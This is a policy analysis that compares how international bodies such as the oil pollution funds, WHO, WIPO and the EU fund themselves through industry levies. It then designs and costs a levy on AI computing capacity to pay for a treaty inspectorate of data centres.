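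Companies that pay late owe interest (6.5% in 2025), and member states must use their own laws to make them pay. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the fund delays compensation to that state's public authorities after a spill. In February 2026 this rule applied to 15 states, and 36 could not sit on the executive committee, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026). A government that does not expect a spill has little reason to worry about either penalty.

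Oil and shipping associations attend the fund's meetings as observers. They have no vote and governments can overrule them, but they have influence and argue over details that affect who pays. In November 2025, for example, the oil companies' marine forum and the shipowners' chamber disagreed about which log entries should prove that a tanker carries no oil residue (IOPC Funds, 2025). Under a separate agreement, shipowners and oil companies are supposed to correct the balance if either side bears more than 60% of the cost of claims. A 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86%, but nothing changed because claims from one large spill were still open.

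The United States and China are both very large oil importers, but the United States is only an observer, and in China the treaty applies only to Hong Kong. The fund's record therefore shows little about whether either government would let an international body bill companies on its territory.

### Drug companies pay for flu monitoring

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses and track how they change. Vaccine makers need this information to choose the right strains. In 2011 all WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which makers of flu vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network pay a combined $28 million a year. That was about half the network's running costs at the time.

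WHO sends out a questionnaire each year to find out who should pay, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. It goes to current contributors, companies and institutions that do flu research, and everyone listed in a database as having received virus material under the framework. The database can help WHO identify companies that avoid coming forward. Each company's share depends on its type and capacity, which is harder to measure than tonnes of oil.

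The framework is a resolution of WHO's members, and WHO cannot fine a company that does not pay. But WHO has leverage because companies want the viruses. More than 100 recipients have signed agreements connected with this material, and WHO has secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production through the framework, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Companies may also think that $28 million, divided among the whole industry, is too little to justify a public dispute.

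WHO has collected $350 million over the framework's 15 years, about 83% of what 15 full payments of $28 million would have raised. The gap could come from a slow start or late payments as well as from companies that refused to pay. A fixed sum also buys less as prices rise, over a third less after 15 years if inflation is 3% a year. A frozen budget causes the same problem at the IAEA.

Independent technical experts review the projects that the money pays for, which limits the companies' control over how it is spent. The bigger long-term risk is that companies will need the network less. A company that can work from a virus's published genetic sequence may not need a physical sample, and the database would then not list it as having received one.

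### Patent applicants pay for WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, relies little on contributions from its member states. Its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* projects an income of 945 million Swiss francs over the two years, 96% of it from fees. Member states contribute 35.2 million francs, less than 4% of the total.

Most of the fees come from a system that lets an inventor seek patents in many countries with one international application. WIPO expects about 560,000 applications over the two years and 718 million francs in fees from them, or roughly 1,280 francs each. Applicants usually pay through a patent office when they file. An application lapses if the fee remains unpaid, so WIPO does not need to pursue debtors.

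The risk is that people will file fewer applications. WIPO forecasts 5.1% fewer applications for 2026 and 2027 than it had budgeted for in the previous two years. It still plans to spend 3.2% more and expects a small surplus, even though it based its estimate of fee income on its chief economist's pessimistic scenario. WIPO was already trying to reduce its dependence on patent fees in 2018 (New, *WIPO Looks To Diversify Its Revenue Sources From High Dependence On PCT*, 2018), but it has made little progress. These fees were expected to supply 76.7% of its income in 2018 and 2019 (Intellectual Property Watch, *WIPO proposes 10 percent cut*, 2017) and now supply 76%.

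Governments control WIPO even though they pay for little of it, so states can evidently keep their authority over a secretariat without providing most of its funding. When members discussed the current budget, the United States wanted to remove every reference to the UN's development goals, but most members wanted to keep them and prevailed, according to *WIPO Budget Committee*.

The applicants' influence is less direct. WIPO treats them as customers, as a registry should, and about a third of its spending goes towards making its filing systems faster and better. But WIPO earns more when people file more patents, which gives it a financial interest in the growth of the activity it manages. An inspectorate with the same kind of income would lose money if it recommended a halt.

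### Online platforms pay the EU to supervise them

The EU's fee on large online platforms is closer to what an inspectorate would need, because the companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. It estimates the next year's cost of supervision and divides it among the companies, mainly by number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so loss-making companies pay nothing.

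The first year's fees came to roughly €45 million. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is trivial for a company of Meta's size, but Meta and TikTok both sued. Foo's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* reported that they argued the calculation method was flawed and made their fees disproportionate.

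On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the two companies' fees for 2023, mostly on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

The court accepted that the Commission could use one common method to count users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). It also found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. The companies got no money back, and the court gave the Commission up to 12 months from when the judgments became final to replace the decisions.

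The Commission appealed against both rulings, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026), and an appeal delays the start of the 12 months. The Commission has kept charging fees in the meantime. Its report covers the fees it levied in 2025 to pay for supervision in 2026.

The companies won in court, but the Commission kept its income. That outcome depended on a strong legal system. EU law allows the Commission to enforce a company's debt through national courts. An international secretariat would have that power only if its member states granted it.

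The fee has not stopped the Commission from enforcing the Act. By December 2025 it had issued its first decision that a platform had broken the Act, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. One decision is weak evidence of independence, but the arrangement has some sensible protections. The companies have no vote on the Commission's budget, and they cannot lower their fees, at least within the year, by persuading it to investigate less.

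In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, will owe no fee for any year that follows a loss. A cap based on profit can therefore exempt a company that needs a lot of supervision and leave profitable companies to cover more of the cost.

### Where governments resisted

Governments have been much less willing to create new levies than companies have been to pay existing ones. France began charging air passengers in 2006 to help fund Unitaid, which works to make HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatments cheaper and easier to get. The charge is easy to collect, since tickets are easy to count and airlines can add a few euros to the fare, yet fewer than a dozen countries adopted it. Britain, one of Unitaid's founders, contributed from its ordinary budget instead. The money also goes to national governments first, so they can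 keep some of it for other purposes.

A much larger charge met stronger opposition at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. In April 2025 its members approved a plan to charge large ships $100 to $380 for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit above set limits. Estimates put the income above $10 billion a year, more than 200 times the latest oil levy. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. In October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision on adopting it for a year. No ship has paid the charge yet, and IMO rules require at least 16 months between adopting such a measure and putting it into force.

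The IAEA has no levy on industry, but Shea (2006) suggested a surcharge on nuclear power in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, a talk published in 2008. The surcharge would be a fixed percentage of a price, so income would rise with inflation without governments having to renegotiate it. Shea estimated that 1% of nuclear generating costs would raise $700 million a year from the United States alone, almost six times what the IAEA spent on verification in 2005.

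That estimate looks too high. American reactors generated about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the time, so $700 million would be 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was about 1% of the price customers paid for electricity, and nuclear power cost much less than that price to generate. But a fifth of the $700 million would still have covered the whole verification budget.

The surcharge would probably have required an amendment to the IAEA's Statute, which two thirds of the members have to ratify. Shea thought it might fit better into a new agreement, such as a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, but states never concluded one. More than a decade later, Rockwood and colleagues listed the surcharge among past ideas for funding safeguards and recommended studying whether such alternatives were feasible. This suggests that the idea never reached serious negotiations.

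A likely reason, based on Shea's own account of IAEA budgets, is that governments resist increases partly because a stronger agency might one day act against their interests. The surcharge appealed to Shea mainly because it would have given the agency a large income without an annual argument over its budget, which was probably its main drawback for governments. It would also have fallen most heavily on countries with many reactors. The two largest producers of nuclear power at the time, the United States and France, had nuclear weapons and did not have to accept full IAEA safeguards, so their utilities would have paid mainly for inspections in other countries.

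Shea's model was a US charge of 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear waste disposal. Utilities paid it for three decades, but the government never opened a disposal site. The utilities sued, and the charge fell to zero in 2014. Companies may accept a levy for a long time if they expect something in return, but it becomes hard to defend once they can show they are getting nothing.

### What makes a levy reliable

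The four established charges differ most in what happens when a company does not pay:

| | Oil funds | WHO flu framework | WIPO patent fees | EU platform fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy base | Tonnes of oil received by sea | Company type and capacity | Applications filed | Users, with a cap based on profit |
| Rate | About 2.4 pence a tonne for March 2026 | Shares of a fixed total | About 1,280 francs per application | At most 0.05% of net income |
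| Collector | The fund | WHO | Patent offices and WIPO | European Commission |
| Yearly yield | £34.5 million | $28 million | 359 million francs | About €45 million at first |
| If a company does not pay | Interest, action under national law, delayed compensation for its government | No fine, but companies want access to viruses | The application lapses | Enforcement through national courts |
| Payers' influence | Observers without a vote | Experts review the spending | Treated as customers | Lawsuits |

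The strongest protection against non-payment is a service that stops when payment stops. WIPO easily collects fees from a huge number of payers in many countries, so a levy does not need a small number of payers if the collector can withhold something they want. Where it cannot, having few payers helps because the collector can identify and pursue each one, but each then has more at stake. Meta's expected fee was about a quarter of the EU's first-year total, which makes a lawsuit worthwhile, and two companies account for most of what the oil fund is owed.

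Charges should be based on something outsiders can check. Ports and customs offices keep records of oil deliveries, so the fund can estimate deliveries that a government has not reported. A drug company's "capacity" is easier to dispute, and a platform's user count depends on the counting method. The EU case shows that even a sound method can fail in court if the supervisor adopts it in the wrong way.

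National law matters most when the payer gets no direct benefit. The oil fund can invoice a company in any member state, but it relies on governments to report the oil and to make companies pay. When governments do neither, the fund's penalties have often failed for years to change their behaviour. Letting governments collect the money would not solve this because they could then hold it back, as Unitaid's experience suggests.

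There is less evidence about industry capture of these bodies than about payment. There is little sign that companies have gained favourable decisions by paying, possibly because none of the four bodies gives them a vote on its budget. The levy base is a greater concern, because if a body's income rises with the number of patents, flights or tonnes, its managers have a reason to want more of them. The oil fund avoids this by setting its budget first and then calculating the rate, so it gains nothing when companies ship more oil.

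The larger gap in the evidence is that few of these bodies police the companies that fund them. The oil funds compensate victims, WHO's network tracks viruses, and WIPO registers applications. Only the EU's fee pays for investigations of the payers, and it has existed for about three years. UNMOVIC did inspect the country whose oil revenue funded it, but Iraq had little choice about paying because its oil revenue went into an account the UN controlled.

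## Designing a levy on computing power

A compute levy would charge AI companies for their chips, data centres or computation and reserve the money for the secretariat. The first design choice is the levy base, the quantity on which companies pay. This choice matters most under a treaty that halts AI development, because some bases would shrink while inspectors still had the same chips to monitor.

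### What to charge for

| Levy base | How easy it is to measure | How companies could evade it | Payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Easy, from factory and sales records | Secret production, or a low stated price | Five designers sell most of them |
| Installed capacity | Fairly easy once a chip register exists | Hiding chips, which also breaks the treaty | Five companies own 71% |
| Computation used in training | Hard, because someone has to review each run | Splitting a run, or calling it customer service | Probably a few dozen developers |
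| Data-centre electricity | Easy on the grid, harder with private generators | Mixing AI with ordinary computing | Thousands of sites |
| Cloud revenue | Fairly easy, from company accounts | Using chips in-house, or booking sales abroad | A few giants and many small firms |

A levy on chip sales would need to bill very few companies. Of the computing capacity that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5%, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, and Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied the rest. But charging a percentage of the price would treat these companies unequally. Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of about 75%, whereas Google has bought its chips mainly for its own use from suppliers such as Broadcom, so the levy could apply only to the supplier's price. A fixed charge for each H100-equivalent would be fairer.

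An annual charge on installed capacity would use the register that inspectors need anyway. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, and acknowledges that real performance can differ from the specification. A levy based on this measure would overcharge owners of chips with slow memory relative to what those chips can do. The treaty should set the formula, because otherwise companies will lobby for the one that suits their own chips.

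The levy should cover all the chips an owner holds, including those not in use. In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Inspectors would have to monitor a stock that large even if none of the chips were running.

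A charge on training comes closest to the polluter-pays principle because it falls on the companies that build new models. But it would also turn technical disputes into disputes about money, since a company's bill would go up if inspectors decided that a cluster had been training a model rather than serving customers. The number of operations used in training is also a poor guide to harm, because a run that only matches existing models adds much less danger than one that goes beyond them.

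Electricity meter readings are hard to dispute, but electricity use is a poor measure of AI computation. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. A charge of 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour on that would raise about $200 million, but much of it would come from banks, video services and email. Epoch AI estimates that even in an AI data centre, only about half the power goes to the chips. Operators with older chips would also pay more for the same computation.

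Cloud revenue misses companies that train models on their own chips, and it misses military data centres entirely.

Politicians have mostly talked about another base, the token. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed taxing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Steyer suggested "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not name the fraction. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objected that nobody can say exactly what one token is. A developer could therefore cut its tax by redesigning its model to split text into longer pieces, without reducing the work the model does.

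Installed capacity looks like the best base for regular income. Sales records would still be useful as a check, because inspectors are looking for chips that were sold but never declared.

### How high the rate would be

For a given budget, the rate follows from a simple formula:

rate = budget ÷ (base × share actually collected)

The IAEA spends about $200 million a year on nuclear verification, close to the estimated cost of a frontier AI inspectorate. A secretariat with a $1 billion budget could pay for the larger inspectorate needed to cover all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and for round-the-clock resident inspectors at the largest sites. It would have about $260 million left for equipment and research.

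Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $430 billion a year at that pace. Networking equipment made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in an earlier period, according to Epoch AI. Leaving out that share gives roughly $360 billion a year for Nvidia's chips. Other chip designers probably bring the total to more than $400 billion, so $400 billion is a cautious base for the levy.

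The earlier estimate of 40 million H100-equivalents of installed capacity is still reasonable. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports that more than 60 large sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction, so the number of chips in use could be well below that. The table includes a case with only 20 million.

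| | $200 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Percentage of chip sales** | | |
| Sales of $400 billion, 90% collected | 0.056% | 0.28% |
| Sales of $400 billion, 50% collected | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| Sales of $40 billion, 50% collected | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| **Yearly charge per H100-equivalent** | | |
| 40 million installed, 90% collected | $5.56 | $27.78 |
| 40 million installed, 50% collected | $10 | $50 |
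| 20 million installed, 50% collected | $20 | $100 |

These rates are low. At $2.50 an hour, $5.56 rents one H100 for a little over two hours. A sales levy of 0.056% would add $17 to the price of a $30,000 chip. Even if half the owners refused to pay and the world had only half as many chips as expected, a $1 billion secretariat would cost the remaining owners $100 a year per H100-equivalent, or about 40 hours' rent.

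A low rate also protects the accuracy of the register. An owner who hid 10,000 H100s to avoid the charge of $5.56 per chip would save about $56,000 a year, which is hardly worth the risk of being accused of breaking a treaty. Some people will still hide chips to train a forbidden model, but the levy would give them almost no extra reason to hide them.

All these figures depend on somebody recalculating the rate every year. A fixed percentage of sales would be much riskier. If the world's chip sales fell to $47.5 billion, which is what Nvidia alone earned from data centres in the year to January 2024, a levy fixed at 0.056% would raise about $27 million instead of $200 million. Sales at that level would not be low by past standards, since that was a boom year at the time.

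An adjustable rate can still leave a funding gap for part of a year. Installed capacity is more predictable than sales, because most of next year's chips are already in place or on order. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. With a constant budget, the charge per chip would therefore fall as long as this growth continued.

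### Who could collect the money

The secretariat could charge chip designers a fee to register new chips and refuse registration until they pay. This would give it the kind of leverage WIPO has over patent applicants. Members would have to ban the installation of unregistered chips. Collecting from manufacturers instead would involve even fewer payers, but TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and China claims as its own territory. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a treaty that gave Taiwan's government a formal role in collecting the money.

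Customs offices are another possibility, and the United States has already tried it. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the US government received 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government used an import tariff:

1. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where an independent laboratory has to test them before they can go to China.
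2. Customs charges 25% of their value when they arrive. Chips for American data centres and many other domestic uses are exempt.
3. The chips go on to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they re-export, but not in this case, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

The legality of this arrangement was still unsettled in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which identified three possible problems. First, the tariff relies on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security, but these chips seem to enter the country only so that the government can charge for letting them leave. Second, export-control law forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications.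 Third, a court might decide that the tariff is really a tax on exports. Supporters can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and that companies could avoid it by making the chips there.

The courts may never settle the question. Chip companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked for company records and did not try to stop the charge.

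The arrangement shows how quickly revenue from sales can arrive and disappear. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, 25% would be $600 million, enough to run a frontier inspectorate for about three years. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped and the company had no current plans for more. Kress gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. A treaty levy would have a much wider base than one chip family sold to one country, but either government could still stop a large part of the trade without breaking any promise to pay.

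Customs collection also misses chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips made and used in China.

National tax offices could charge data-centre owners directly, and they have the staff and legal powers to make companies pay. In the United States, however, the money would normally go to the Treasury, and Congress would have to approve passing it on, so the secretariat would again be waiting for Congress. A federal tax on owning property may also count as a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires the government to divide among the states by population. That would make little sense for chips, since data centres are not spread evenly among the states. Congress could probably avoid this problem by charging for a licence to operate a large data centre.

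The secretariat could also send its own invoices, as the oil funds do. The treaty would then have to specify who owes the levy, how to calculate it and what the maximum rate is. Each member's law would have to make unpaid invoices enforceable as debts in its courts. American lawmakers would probably object to letting an international body set a tax, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. A ceiling written into American law might satisfy some of them. With a ceiling of $50 per H100-equivalent, the secretariat could raise $1 billion even if it collected the levy on only half of the world's capacity.

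Direct invoices look like the best option, provided that each government guarantees what its own companies owe. If a company refused to pay, the secretariat could claim the money from the government, and the company would be in dispute with its own tax office. The levy could leave out small users by exempting clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the earlier estimates, this would remove some 20,000 payers but only about 5% of the base, and the charge would rise from $5.56 to $5.85.

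### When sales stop but the chips remain

A halt would probably cut chip sales sharply, because companies buy many of their chips to train and run larger models. The inspectors would have at least as much work as before, because they would still need to check existing chips and would have to supervise owners who move or destroy them.

Suppose the secretariat needs $200 million a year and sets its rates just before a halt that cuts sales by 90%. AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though experts disagree about how many, according to Epoch AI. If owners retire 15% of their capacity each year and replace none of it, the income in millions of dollars would be:

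| | Sales levy, fixed rate | Capacity charge, fixed rate | $5 billion endowment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Year before the halt | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| First year | 20 | 170 | 200 |
| Third year | 20 | 123 | 200 |
| Fifth year | 20 | 89 | 200 |

The capacity charge gives the secretariat several years to adjust. To keep its income at $200 million in the fifth year, it would have to raise the charge from $5.56 to about $12.50, which is still less than a day's rent for an H100. If the treaty let owners replace worn-out chips, the base would shrink much less.

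A sales levy could also still fund the secretariat after a 90% fall in chip sales if its rate rose to 0.56%. A treaty that banned new chips altogether would be a more serious problem, because the levy would then raise nothing. Even if a few sales continued, they would be an odd source of funds, because a hospital that bought a few new chips would be paying for inspectors to monitor millions of old chips owned by others.

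An endowment is the only one of the three options that does not depend on chips at all once it is fully funded. A levy at the height of a boom could fund it. At current sales, if 90% of the levy is collected, the rate would need to be 1.4% for one year, or just under 0.5% for three years.

The difficulty is that a treaty negotiated in a crisis might take effect after the boom has ended. In that case the secretariat could fill the endowment with a one-off charge on chips that companies already own. A charge of $139 per H100-equivalent would raise $5 billion if 90% of it were collected. Companies that had just lost much of their business would resent the charge. It should fall due before they have time to sell or scrap their chips.

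The levy could instead fill only the smaller endowment described earlier, which would leave members in control of most of the budget. A one-off charge of about $42 would raise the $1.5 billion for that endowment, which would yield $60 million a year. An annual charge of about $3.90 would raise the other $140 million, and the members' yearly vote would determine its rate.

### Auctioning permits to train models

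Christoph would raise money by auctioning permits to use computation, much as the European Union auctions permits to emit carbon dioxide. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total computation used for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade permits with each other. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties. Some of the revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

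Suppose the regulator auctions 10,000 permits, each good for 10^24 operations. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations would normally need 100 permits, but might need only 80 with a good safety rating or 150 with a poor one. If the permits sold for $20,000 each, they would raise $200 million and add around 1% to the cost of renting the chips.

The main attraction is that developers would save money by being safer, which they could not do under a flat levy. An auction would also give the permits to the companies that value them most, without a regulator having to choose who gets them.

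But an auction is a less reliable way to fund inspectors than a charge on capacity. The EU issued too many carbon permits at first, and their price crashed. Christoph points out that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47%, but an inspectorate could not have waited for the price to recover. If the AI permits sold for $5,000 instead of $20,000, three quarters of the income would disappear.

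The secretariat would also have a financial interest in its own decisions. It would earn more by selling more permits, and a harsh safety rating would make a developer buy more of them. Another body should set the cap and the ratings, or the surplus should go elsewhere. Under MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs, there would be few permits to auction.

Christoph acknowledges that developers might split up their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance. Enforcing the permits would require the same inspectors and the same ability to recognize disguised training as enforcing a ban, so permits would not make verification easier. They are better suited to a treaty that slows development than to one that stops it.

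### Who would bear the cost

Companies would probably pass much of the levy on to their customers. At $2.50 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $21,900, so a charge of $27.78 adds 0.13%. A customer paying $20 a month for an AI model would pay at most about 30 cents more a year, even if the levy funded a $1 billion secretariat. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, told Bloomberg Government that any special tax on AI would hurt innovation and that consumers would end up paying it. He is probably right about consumers, but at these rates the harm to innovation would be too small to notice.

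A better reason for concern is that governments may want much more money from the same source. Most proposals to tax AI aim to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI took people's jobs. US payroll taxes were expected to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, more than four times as much as corporate taxes. Senator Mark Kelly suggested that AI companies contribute to an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers. OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or new taxes on automated labour. As of May 2026, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress.

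Taxes on that scale would undermine verification if they fell on chips, because they would give owners a strong reason to hide them. To replace even a tenth of US payroll taxes, governments would have to charge about $5,000 a year for every H100-equivalent in the world. An owner who hid 10,000 of them would save $50 million a year, and the register would lose much of its value. Governments that want large sums from AI would do better to tax profits or consumption and keep the charge on chips small.

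Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor, suggested that AI companies could pay their US taxes in stock. That might suit a national treasury, which would share in the industry's growth. But stock would be a bad way to fund inspectors, for the same reason that their endowment should not hold AI shares. A cash levy is safer, as long as the secretariat sets its budget first, as the oil funds do.

Dependence on a few companies is harder to avoid. The five largest owners of chips would pay about $142 million of a $200 million budget, or $28 million each on average. None of them would have a vote, but they could all refuse to pay at once or challenge the same invoice in court. The government guarantee would cover any shortfall, and the secretariat should keep enough cash to operate during a lawsuit.

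### What Washington and Beijing might accept

A charge on capacity would divide the cost very differently from the IAEA's scale. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Owners of chips in the United States would therefore pay around $144 million of a $200 million budget, and owners in China around $20 million. Under the IAEA's scale, the US government would owe about $50 million and the Chinese government about $38 million. A sales levy would be even more lopsided, because China's Huawei supplied only about 3% of the capacity that the five leading designers shipped in late 2025.

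The United States has a reason to prefer contributions based on national income, and China a charge on computing capacity. The sums are trivial for both countries, but an American politician could easily describe the levy as a foreign tax on American companies.

The record of recent international tax agreements is discouraging. More than 140 countries, including the United States and China, committed to a two-part reform of how governments tax multinational companies. The first part, which would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies earn from customers within their borders, has stalled, mainly over American objections. The second part, a minimum tax rate of 15%, is going ahead but won't apply to American multinationals, according to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*. The revenue from that reform would at least go to national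 governments. The US also used tariff threats to help delay the shipping charge, which would have raised money through an international body.

An AI levy has two advantages over those plans. It would raise a tiny fraction of the money, and it would pay for something both governments would want if they had signed the treaty, namely inspections of each other's data centres. Those advantages might be enough, but nobody has tested this.

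Negotiators could also let each government choose how to raise its share. Under the IAEA's scale, the United States would owe $50 million, which it could collect from owners of American data centres at about $1.90 per H100-equivalent. China could raise its $38 million by charging about $11 per H100-equivalent, or pay from its ordinary budget. This would give up a single worldwide rate and make the secretariat depend on governments again. To limit that risk, the treaty could let the secretariat invoice data-centre owners directly whenever a government was more than 90 days late.

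If the United States and China refused to let their companies pay, the levy would lose 82% of its base. Owners elsewhere could still raise $200 million by paying about $31 per H100-equivalent, but they would have little reason to do so if inspectors also could not enter American and Chinese data centres.
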